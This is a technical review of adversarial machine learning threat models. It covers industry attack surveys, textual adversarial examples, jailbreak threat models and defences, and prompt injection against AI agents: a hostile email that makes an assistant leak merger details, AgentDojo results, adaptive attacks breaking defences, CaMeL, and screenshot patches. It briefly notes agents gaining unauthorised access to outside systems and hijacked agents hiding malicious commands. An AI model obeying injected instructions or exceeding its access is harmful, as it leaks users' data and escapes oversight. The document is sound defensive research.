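Kumar, Nyström and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports which attack each of 28 organisations thought would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, though the published counts add up to 29. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, but the sample had few if any makers of cars or drones. One security analyst said that the organisation worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

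For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five described evasion, but two of those reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that they doubted were deliberate. In the one fairly clear case of evasion, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances.

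In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about access instead of incidents. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack needs. 34.6% gave outsiders access to the inputs, whether or not they also gave access to the model. Even the higher figure is an upper limit on how often the norm-bounded attacker is realistic, because someone who can submit an input may not be able to set every value in it.

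Query limits also differed from those in research. Of eleven black-box attacks in the literature, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. More than a third allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about another 16% set no limit.

These figures cover only the access that companies intend to give. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, a misconfigured server exposed source code and credentials belonging to the face recognition company Clearview AI, which could have given an attacker white-box access. In another, the email security company Proofpoint wrote its model's scores into message headers, and researchers used the scores to train a copy of the model and evade the original.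 In a third, staff at the security company Kaspersky tested their own malware detector.

Only the fourth case involved criminals. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of other people, then fed them to a face recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Like the norm-bounded attacker, they had full control over the pixels, but they used it to submit entirely new images.

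Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders should watch for the preparation of an attack as well as the attack itself. They tested Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when a query closely resembles one of the previous 50. Against a query-only attack on CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it caught the attacker in 76 of 100 trials on an ordinary network and 87 of 100 on an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network took slightly more queries to fool, which may have given the detector more chances to catch the attacker, although a difference this small could be chance. Mixing harmless images into the queries raised the attacker's success against the adversarially trained network from 13 trials to 23. The detector also can't catch any work that the attacker does on a copy of the model.

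### Ad blockers and artists' cloaking tools

Ad blocking and artists' cloaking tools fit the idea of a small change much better. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on visual ad blockers works only if the advertisements still look normal to users. In his talk, Carlini judged that the attack offered new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model.

The threat model is credible, but Tramèr and colleagues carried out the attack themselves, so their attack isn't evidence of what ad networks do. Most ad blockers rely mainly on lists of known addresses and page elements, so ad networks have little reason to perturb pixels. Facebook's known countermeasure was to scramble the page code around the word "Sponsored" so that blockers could not find it. This doesn't alter the visible page, so the pixel perturbation is zero under every norm.

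Artists use cloaking tools to stop image generators from imitating their style. The best known is Glaze, from Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023). For each artwork, Glaze makes a second version in a very different style, then slightly alters the original until a neural network represents it much like the second version. A generator later trained on the altered works should learn the wrong style. This is poisoning, because it acts on training, but it uses the same kind of calculation as an adversarial example. Artists want their published work to look unaltered, so the change has to be small. Glaze limits it with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used, rather than with a pixel norm.

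Some artists add optimised, barely visible perturbations to their images to protect them from imitation with generative AI, but this protection is doubtful. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple steps, such as adding noise to the images and then upscaling them, defeated Glaze and similar tools. The artist is also at a disadvantage because she has to publish first. She can't improve an image's protection once people have copied it, while an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, had raised the same problem with tools that protect photographs from face recognition.

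### Costs and automation

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most attackers compare what they expect to gain from an attack with what it costs them, and that defenders should weigh the likelihood and damage of an attack against the cost of a defence. The researchers reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against such attacks, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention costs, 63% used images as test data, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% ran experiments on real systems.

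Many papers count an attack's queries, which can misrepresent the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. A single contestant had succeeded by day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982, apparently with an automated method that needed little human work.

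Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 Twitter exchange that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common trace for defenders to recognise. Biggio agreed that Lp norms were of little use for malware, but thought that searching over realistic changes to a program could still reveal blind spots.

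If engineering is the main expense, AI systems that write code could change the calculation. Let a successful attack be worth $V$. A simple trick succeeds with probability $p_s$ and costs $c_s$, and an optimised attack succeeds with probability $p_g$ and costs $c_g$. The optimised attack is the better choice when

$$(p_g - p_s)\,V > c_g - c_s.$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth $V$ = £100 to the attacker. A simple trick works 30% of the time and costs £5, while an optimised attack works 50% of the time and costs £50. The optimised attack costs £45 more but raises her expected gain by only £20, so she uses the trick. If automation makes both methods ten times cheaper, the extra cost falls to £4.50 while the extra gain is still £20, and she should switch. Automation can therefore make optimised attacks the better choice even when it makes simple ones cheaper too. But if a trick such as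 blurring a logo already works nearly every time, automation gives her no reason to switch.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The agent that did best on defences written as teaching exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of those from real research code. Another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences from real code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably break more.

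The benchmark gives the agent the defence's code, which few outsiders have for a commercial system. Researchers can use the same automation to test a defence before they publish it. Attackers can also use ordinary break-ins instead of optimised attacks, and agents may make those break-ins easier too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

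### Missing records

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, still report few documented attacks on deployed systems. They say attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, and have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and earlier work by Grosse and others for this, so their report does not independently confirm those findings.

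Few attacks on deployed systems appear in public records. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". By the end of 2024 the database held 1,130 separate incidents, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Journalists, users and researchers submit them, so an evasion that nobody outside the company notices is unlikely to appear. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) could assemble only 32 security incidents, many of which happened because ordinary security practice was neglected. The published accounts often lacked the detail needed to study the attackers' motives.

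The evidence that attackers make large, visible changes is much stronger than the evidence that they never make small, optimised ones. Anyone can look at the phishing pages and advertisements and see how their makers altered them. An input with a successful small perturbation would look ordinary to both people and the detector, so it could easily go unrecorded.

New laws may be slow to improve the records. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that legislators have postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most spam filters and phishing detectors are unlikely to count as high-risk.

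## Threat models for language models

Spammers and phishers work mostly with words, which can't be changed by a small numerical amount the way a pixel can be changed by 8 levels out of 255. A reader can see any change to a word. To test text classifiers as they had tested image classifiers, researchers needed another way to limit the attacker. They tried several, and a different problem later arose with chat models.

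### Edit distance and synonyms

The closest thing to a norm for text is edit distance, the number of single characters an attacker has to insert, delete or replace. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives several altered versions of the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four edits and alters the meaning. A garbled version containing "5umm3r's" takes nine, but people can still read it. Edit distance is therefore no better at measuring changes in meaning than an Lp norm is at measuring changes in appearance, although limiting edit distance is a reasonable way to model an attacker who relies on misspellings.

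Another approach lets the attacker replace words with synonyms. If $S(w)$ is the set of permitted substitutes for a word $w$, including $w$ itself, she can turn a text $x$ into any member of

$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x_i) \text{ for every word } i\}.$$

If each word in a 20-word sentence has four substitutes, the sentence has $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, versions. The evaluator gives them all the original sentence's label, which saves as much labelling as the norm ball does and carries the same risk of mislabelling.

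Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks of this kind, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both choose substitutes by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from how people use each word. The researchers asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and its "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The test counted this as a successful attack because the model now classified the review as negative, but a person might well have done the same.

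Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits on how much a substitute could differ from the original word, and the new sentence from the old one. They also rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows how these changes affected TextFooler's attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had adapted to each task. In the last two datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

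| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

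Most of the drop came from the limit on individual words. When the researchers removed only that limit, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. The choice of threshold also explained why TextFooler had appeared to improve on GeneticAttack. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. The low success rates under strict limits don't establish that BERT is robust to rewording in general, because an attacker who can paraphrase a whole sentence has many more options than one who swaps single words.

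*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) supports their finding, reporting that four widely used methods often produce substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because they ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. *Double Perturbation* (2021) is more favourable. Its annotators gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for 85% of original test examples and 71% of examples constructed to be vulnerable. These results are compatible, since a clumsy substitute can distort a review without changing its sentiment. Still, if the label changes in up to 29% of cases, it is hard to trust an error rate calculated as if it never does. Some of those cases may be ordinary disagreement between readers.

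### Added sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had avoided the problem by leaving the original text alone. They tested systems that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting words from it. The attacker could add a sentence to the end of the paragraph, as long as it did not contradict the correct answer. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly selected John Elway. It switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

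Jia and Liang scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The first attack lowered the average score across sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. When the attacker could add any ten words, grammatical or not, the average for the four systems they tested this way fell to 6.7. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the first attack, but that attack used the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, which gave people more chances to make an occasional mistake. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2. In a sample of 100 failures by one system, Jia and Liang found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

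These systems overlooked differences that mattered, such as that between a Super Bowl and a Champ Bowl. Jia and Liang called this overstability. It resembles the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues later found in image classifiers.

A system trained on paragraphs with added sentences scored 70.4 under the attack, compared with 34.8 for one with ordinary training. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the same system scored only 39.2. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen in training, much as adversarial training on images fits a network to one norm ball.

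### Forbidden outputs

All these limits exist to keep the correct answer the same. A chat model has no single correct answer to preserve, and the attacker usually wants it to produce something its developer forbids. Let $S(x)$ be the changes that an attacker may make to an image $x$, $C$ the classifier and $c(x)$ the correct label. Let $V^*$ be the set of all texts, $M(x')$ the chat model's reply to a prompt $x'$, and $F$ the set of forbidden replies. The two attackers succeed if

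$$\underbrace{\exists\, x' \in S(x):\ C(x') \neq c(x)}_{\text{image classifier}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\exists\, x' \in V^*:\ M(x') \in F}_{\text{chat model}}$$

The original input $x$ appears twice in the formula on the left. Without the limit $S(x)$, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success when the classifier labeled it "dog". The formula on the right has no $x$. If a developer never wants its model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, giving them is a failure whatever the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the prompt close to any other text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe this as a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints, and consider it one reason progress has become harder to measure.

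The set $F$ isn't fully independent of the prompt. An attacker who writes out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing, and Rando and colleagues dismiss such attacks as trivial. Attackers also usually want an answer to a particular request $q$. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that people's judgments about which outputs are harmful vary with their culture and values. However, none of this gives the evaluator a way to measure the distance between prompts.

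Researchers using a norm ball didn't have to label each altered image, but those studying jailbreaks have to label each reply according to whether it is a forbidden answer to $q$. They usually leave this to another language model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared several such judges with people on 2,000 replies. The judge they used agreed with people 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks.

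The change also removes a useful check on evaluations. An attacker with an unlimited budget should always be able to fool an image classifier, since she can submit a picture of something else. An evaluator who finds otherwise has probably made a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for chat models, because the attacker already has no limit and automated attacks still often fail where skilled people succeed. A failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

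Input-independent goals make stronger attackers worth studying too. An attacker who retrains a language model to reveal dangerous information has gained something even if the model becomes worse at everything else, whereas retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would accomplish little. Defenders can satisfy the formula on the right with a model that refuses every request, so a claim of robustness means little unless the model's usefulness is also measured.

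### An early attempt at reliability

Before jailbreaks became a common research topic, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a text system reliable against attackers who could write anything. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), they gave a language model three sentences of a story, and it had to write a fourth in which nobody was injured. A second model, the classifier, blocked any continuation it classified as describing an injury. The system failed if the classifier let through a continuation that did describe one, however the story was worded.

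People had to label every example because distance from a known text could not determine the label. The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages from fan fiction. They then added three kinds of attack to the training data: 1,492 passages that contractors had written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such passages, and 4,904 passages that contractors had written with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

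Since robust accuracy over a norm ball was not available, they measured how long it took a contractor to find a failure.

| Attack | First classifier | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The team also set the classifier to block any continuation it scored at 0.18% or higher for injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless ones. This barely affected the stories, because the generator could try again, and raters preferred the filtered continuation about as often as an unfiltered one. On 100,033 new passages, 2,447 of them injurious, the final classifier missed two. The first classifier had also missed two, so this test could not detect any benefit from adversarial training. It also could not establish extreme reliability, since at the measured rate about 800 of every million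 injurious continuations would get through.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research described the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. A contractor could still break the final classifier in under half an hour. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline, such as a passage that only implied a death, but Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves. The times in the table therefore describe these contractors, and a more skilled attacker might need less time or cause worse failures. The result still supports the modest claim that adversarial training can make failures harder to find, even when the attacker can write any text.

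### A limit on improbable text

Some automated jailbreaks add strings of gibberish to a request. Boreiko and colleagues proposed a threat model that excludes such prompts by limiting how improbable the text may be. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) occurred in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Dividing the count for a pair by the count for its first token gives $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$, the estimated probability that $w_n$ comes next. They added one to every count so that an unseen pair would not have zero probability. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

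$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

and every run of eight tokens in a prompt must stay below 38,276. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

Suppose most of the seven pairs in a run have probability one in 100, but the rare ones have probability one in a billion. With two rare pairs, the perplexity is $(10^{9 \times 2} \times 10^{2 \times 5})^{1/7} = 10^4$, which is allowed, but with three it is $10^5$, which is not. The attacker can therefore include some nonsense, but not a long string of it.

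This limit applies to a property of the prompt itself, so unlike the norm ball, it needs no original input to compare against. A company can enforce it by rejecting any prompt that exceeds it.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests. The attacker could send one message and knew the model's internals, but could not remove the developer's safety instructions or write the start of the reply. The filter almost completely stopped the two attacks that relied on gibberish until the researchers adapted them to it. The stronger of the two then averaged an 82% success rate, compared with 89% without the filter. The attacks designed to write fluent text passed the filter more easily but succeeded less often.

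A stricter limit helps more. When the limit allowed only 95% of ordinary text, the strongest attack on one model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, could hardly exceed 25% success. But rejecting one ordinary message in twenty would annoy a company's customers. Even the lenient limit is unfair to some languages. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, 29% in German and 68.7% in Finnish, though none in Chinese or Korean. So, like an Lp ball, the limit excludes some inputs that people would consider normal and admits others that they would find strange.

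The threat model lets researchers compare attacks under the same rule and measure the protection added by a filter that requires little computation. It cannot support a claim that a model resists persuasion, role play or any other fluent attack, because the formula does not account for the prompt's meaning. When the researchers replaced the table of pairs with Llama 2's own probabilities, the strongest attack still succeeded 62% of the time but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. They warn that a defender with a fixed computing budget could mistake this extra computation for robustness.

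### Norm balls inside the model

The norm ball has also returned in a different place. A language model converts a prompt $x$ into lists of numbers, and each layer passes new lists to the next. If $h(x)$ stands for the numbers at a chosen layer, a developer can train the model to behave well even when an imaginary attacker changes them slightly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta,\, h(x) + \delta\big)\Big].$$

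Latent adversarial training uses the same objective Mądry and colleagues used for images, but perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives a forbidden reply. Activations vary continuously, whereas words can only be swapped whole, so gradients again indicate how to perturb them. Rando and colleagues trace the method to work that includes two papers from 2024, one by Casper and others and one by Sheshadri and others.

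Bounding perturbations to a model's activations is attractive because prompts with very different wording may produce similar activations. If a model refused at every point within $\epsilon$ of $h(x)$, the activations at one layer, it would refuse every prompt whose activations at that layer fell inside the ball, including jailbreaks nobody had thought of. But adversarial training doesn't prove that a model does this, and the usual Lipschitz certificates don't work for attention layers.

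Even a proof of robustness inside the ball wouldn't show which prompts it covered. A jailbreak may produce numbers far outside the ball, and almost every point inside it corresponds to no text, just as some lists of features belong to no working malware. A failure inside the ball therefore doesn't show that a user could cause it with a prompt. The budget is also hard to interpret because the same $\epsilon$ can be a large change in one model and a small one in another, and training can alter the scale of the numbers. Rando and colleagues include latent training among the defences whose security nobody can quantify formally. Developers who use it still have to test the finished model with real prompts, which an attacker can write without restriction.

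## Threat models for AI agents

In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the prompt herself, whereas in prompt injection she plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An attack on a classifier produces a wrong label, but the harm from an attack on an agent is usually an action, because the agent can call tools that send mail, change files or move money.

An AI agent's developer writes its standing instructions and chooses its tools, and the user gives it a task. The attacker is a third party who can put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, in an email or in the output of a tool. Text can also reach the agent through its memory of earlier sessions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's instructions and the user's own words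 as trusted and everything else as untrusted. Its attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the agent and its defences work, and can adapt the text to them, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that controls its tools.

Let $u$ be the user's request, $z$ the attacker's text, and $E(u, z)$ the state of the user's accounts and files after the agent has finished. If $G$ is the set of states that the attacker wants, she succeeds when

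$$\exists\, z \in V^*:\ E(u, z) \in G,$$

where $V^*$ is again the set of all texts. As with the chat model, no original text limits $z$. But the attacker doesn't choose $u$, so her text has to work alongside a request that she may only be able to guess. Success is also easier to check than it is for a jailbreak, since a program can look up whether the money has left the account.

### An assistant that reads a hostile email

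In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar. The user has no reason to attack the assistant, because he can already do everything it can. But a stranger might send him an email to make the assistant leak confidential information, write to a colleague in his name, or delete a message before he sees it.

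Suppose an attacker emails a user to ask when a delivery is due, and adds an instruction for the user's AI assistant to include whatever it can find about an unannounced merger. The user asks the assistant to reply with the information the sender wants, based on the user's recent emails. When the assistant opens the email, the attacker's instruction enters the model's input together with the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, it searches the mailbox for information about the merger and sends the attacker what it finds.

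The email can look strange, because the user may never read it. He could insist on approving every outgoing message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this would prevent many attacks if he is careful, but an attacker can have the assistant encode the stolen information in invisible characters.

### How AgentDojo scores agents and attackers

The best-known test of such attacks comes from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. They built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker's goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives

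$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security cases from 97 user tasks. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send her as much money as possible. The attack text goes where a third party could plausibly have put it.

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code computes all three scores, mostly by inspecting the environment after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as a judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also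 fool the judge.

In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models were often easier to attack, apparently because weaker ones could not carry out the attacker's task even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's limited ability, so it has to be interpreted together with utility.

The attacker's knowledge also mattered, mainly because mistakes made the attack less effective. One message told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it named neither the model nor the user, 47.7% when it named both correctly, and about 23% when either name was wrong.

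The models tested in 2024 are now old. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. In tests with five language models, attacks on agents without special protection succeeded in 12.9% of cases. This lower figure does not measure progress since 2024, because the agents and their tasks are different. AgentDojo's tasks may also make defences look more effective than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks perform poorly on its tasks.

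### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

AgentDojo was designed for researchers to add new attacks for each defence, but many papers ran only the attacks that came with it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences reworded the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, put a detector in front of the model, or relied on a check that was meant to be secret from the attacker. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

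On AgentDojo, two defences that reworded the prompt let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks. Both let through more than 95% when an automated search kept the most promising attack texts and varied them. Against a model that its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The strongest of four detectors still failed 71% of the time.

This repeats what happened to defences for image classifiers, except that people are still better than automated attacks at finding errors in language models. On images, a short program that follows the gradient does much better than a person. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the test scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Evaluators therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack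 that they can rely on to test a new defence.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker plenty of computing power and many attempts. When attacking a detector, the attacker could also see its confidence. A stranger who sends one email and gets no feedback is much weaker, so the figures show that the defences can fail but are not estimates of how often they would fail in use.

An attacker's chance of success depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's own test of its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker planted text in material that a coding agent read. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that some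 test cases were much harder to break than others.

### CaMeL's separation of control from data

Another approach accepts that the model may be fooled and limits what can happen when it is. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, builds on an idea of the programmer Simon Willison, who suggested dividing the work between two language models. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted material. It writes a short program that completes the task.
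2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program has to extract something from an untrusted text, a second model does it. This model has no tools, and the planner never sees its answers.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

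Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The planner writes a program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or make the assistant delete anything, because the planner fixed those steps before the program read the calendar.

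Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, a term from computer security. Write $P(u)$ for the program that the planner makes from the user's request. For every text that the attacker might write, the sequence of tool calls must be one that the program already allows:

$$\forall z \in V^*:\quad \text{calls}(u, z) \in \text{paths}\big(P(u)\big).$$

Like a robustness certificate, this guarantee holds whatever attack is used. It covers all texts, whereas a certificate covers only the inputs in one norm ball, but it is weaker for each text. The agent's answer may still be wrong, and if the program contains a branch, untrusted data can determine which path the program takes.

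To answer the hostile email, the program has to search the mailbox for whatever the sender wants to know. The second model reads the email to find out what that is, so the hidden passage can still make it answer "the merger". The program then makes its calls exactly as planned, and the reply leaks information about the merger. The policy has to prevent this, and can do so by blocking the reply if the sender isn't entitled to read the messages used to write it. The same policy might block a legitimate answer about a delivery if the date came from an internal email.

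The guarantee also assumes that nobody has tricked the user into pasting hostile text into his request, that the labels and policies are correct, and that the interpreter has no flaws. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's own designers demonstrated side channels, through which information can leak without passing through a tool call that the policy would block. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the planner's programs are in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of this language make it hard to prove where information can flow.

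According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. It is least suited to tasks whose instructions legitimately come from untrusted material, such as a request to do whatever an email asks, because the planner can't write the program without reading the email.

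### Gaps between secured agents

Control-flow integrity for each agent does not guarantee it for a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a messaging agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the instruction as data and followed their original programs. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

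Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, so that the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases when each agent had its own CaMeL and in 0.0% with the remedy. The database attack got through the first arrangement despite its low average rate. A benchmark average is a poor guide to whether a guarantee holds, because an attacker can target the cases where the defence fails. The remedy also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though by less for the most capable models.

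Other tests of defences outside the model give mixed results. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and Progent, a system that restricts each tool call by rules, on five models. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by about two thirds or more on three of the four models where this was measured. The benchmark's designers had adapted both systems to command-line agents, and they caution that their results do not extend to every version of either. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, found that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one attack template, so this is weak evidence that such defences can withstand the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues ran.

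### Altered images on the screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. This brings the norm ball back. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, study an attacker who controls one region of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or a desktop background. Let $s$ be the screenshot, $R$ the attacker's region, $p$ the text that the agent receives, and $y$ the commands that she wants it to issue. She looks for

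$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\ L\big(f(p,\, s + \delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and } \delta = 0 \text{ outside } R,$$

where $f$ is the agent's model and the loss $L$ is small when $f$ is likely to output $y$. This is projected gradient descent with a chosen target, as in the work on image classifiers, but the attack has more to survive. The agent shrinks the screenshot before the model sees it, and a separate program marks the buttons and text on the screen, which the perturbation must not disturb. Aichberger and colleagues report that their images still worked with requests and screen layouts that they had not used in making them.

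This attacker has a reason to keep her changes small. The user may look at the same screen, and he would probably remove a picture that displayed commands to his agent but has no reason to object to one that looks normal. It doesn't matter if the perturbation changes the picture's correct label, because sending the user's files to a stranger is wrong whatever the picture shows. The choice of $\epsilon$ is still arbitrary, and if the user isn't watching, plain text on a web page may work just as well.

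The attacker also needs the model's gradients, which she has only for models whose weights are public. Tests on live web pages suggest that completing an attack is harder than fooling the model once. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed computed patches on pages they controlled and ran 600 trials with five publicly available agents or models. The attack succeeded from start to finish in 20.3% of the trials. In some of the successful trials, the agent ran the malicious command and then continued the user's task, so the user might see nothing wrong in the result.

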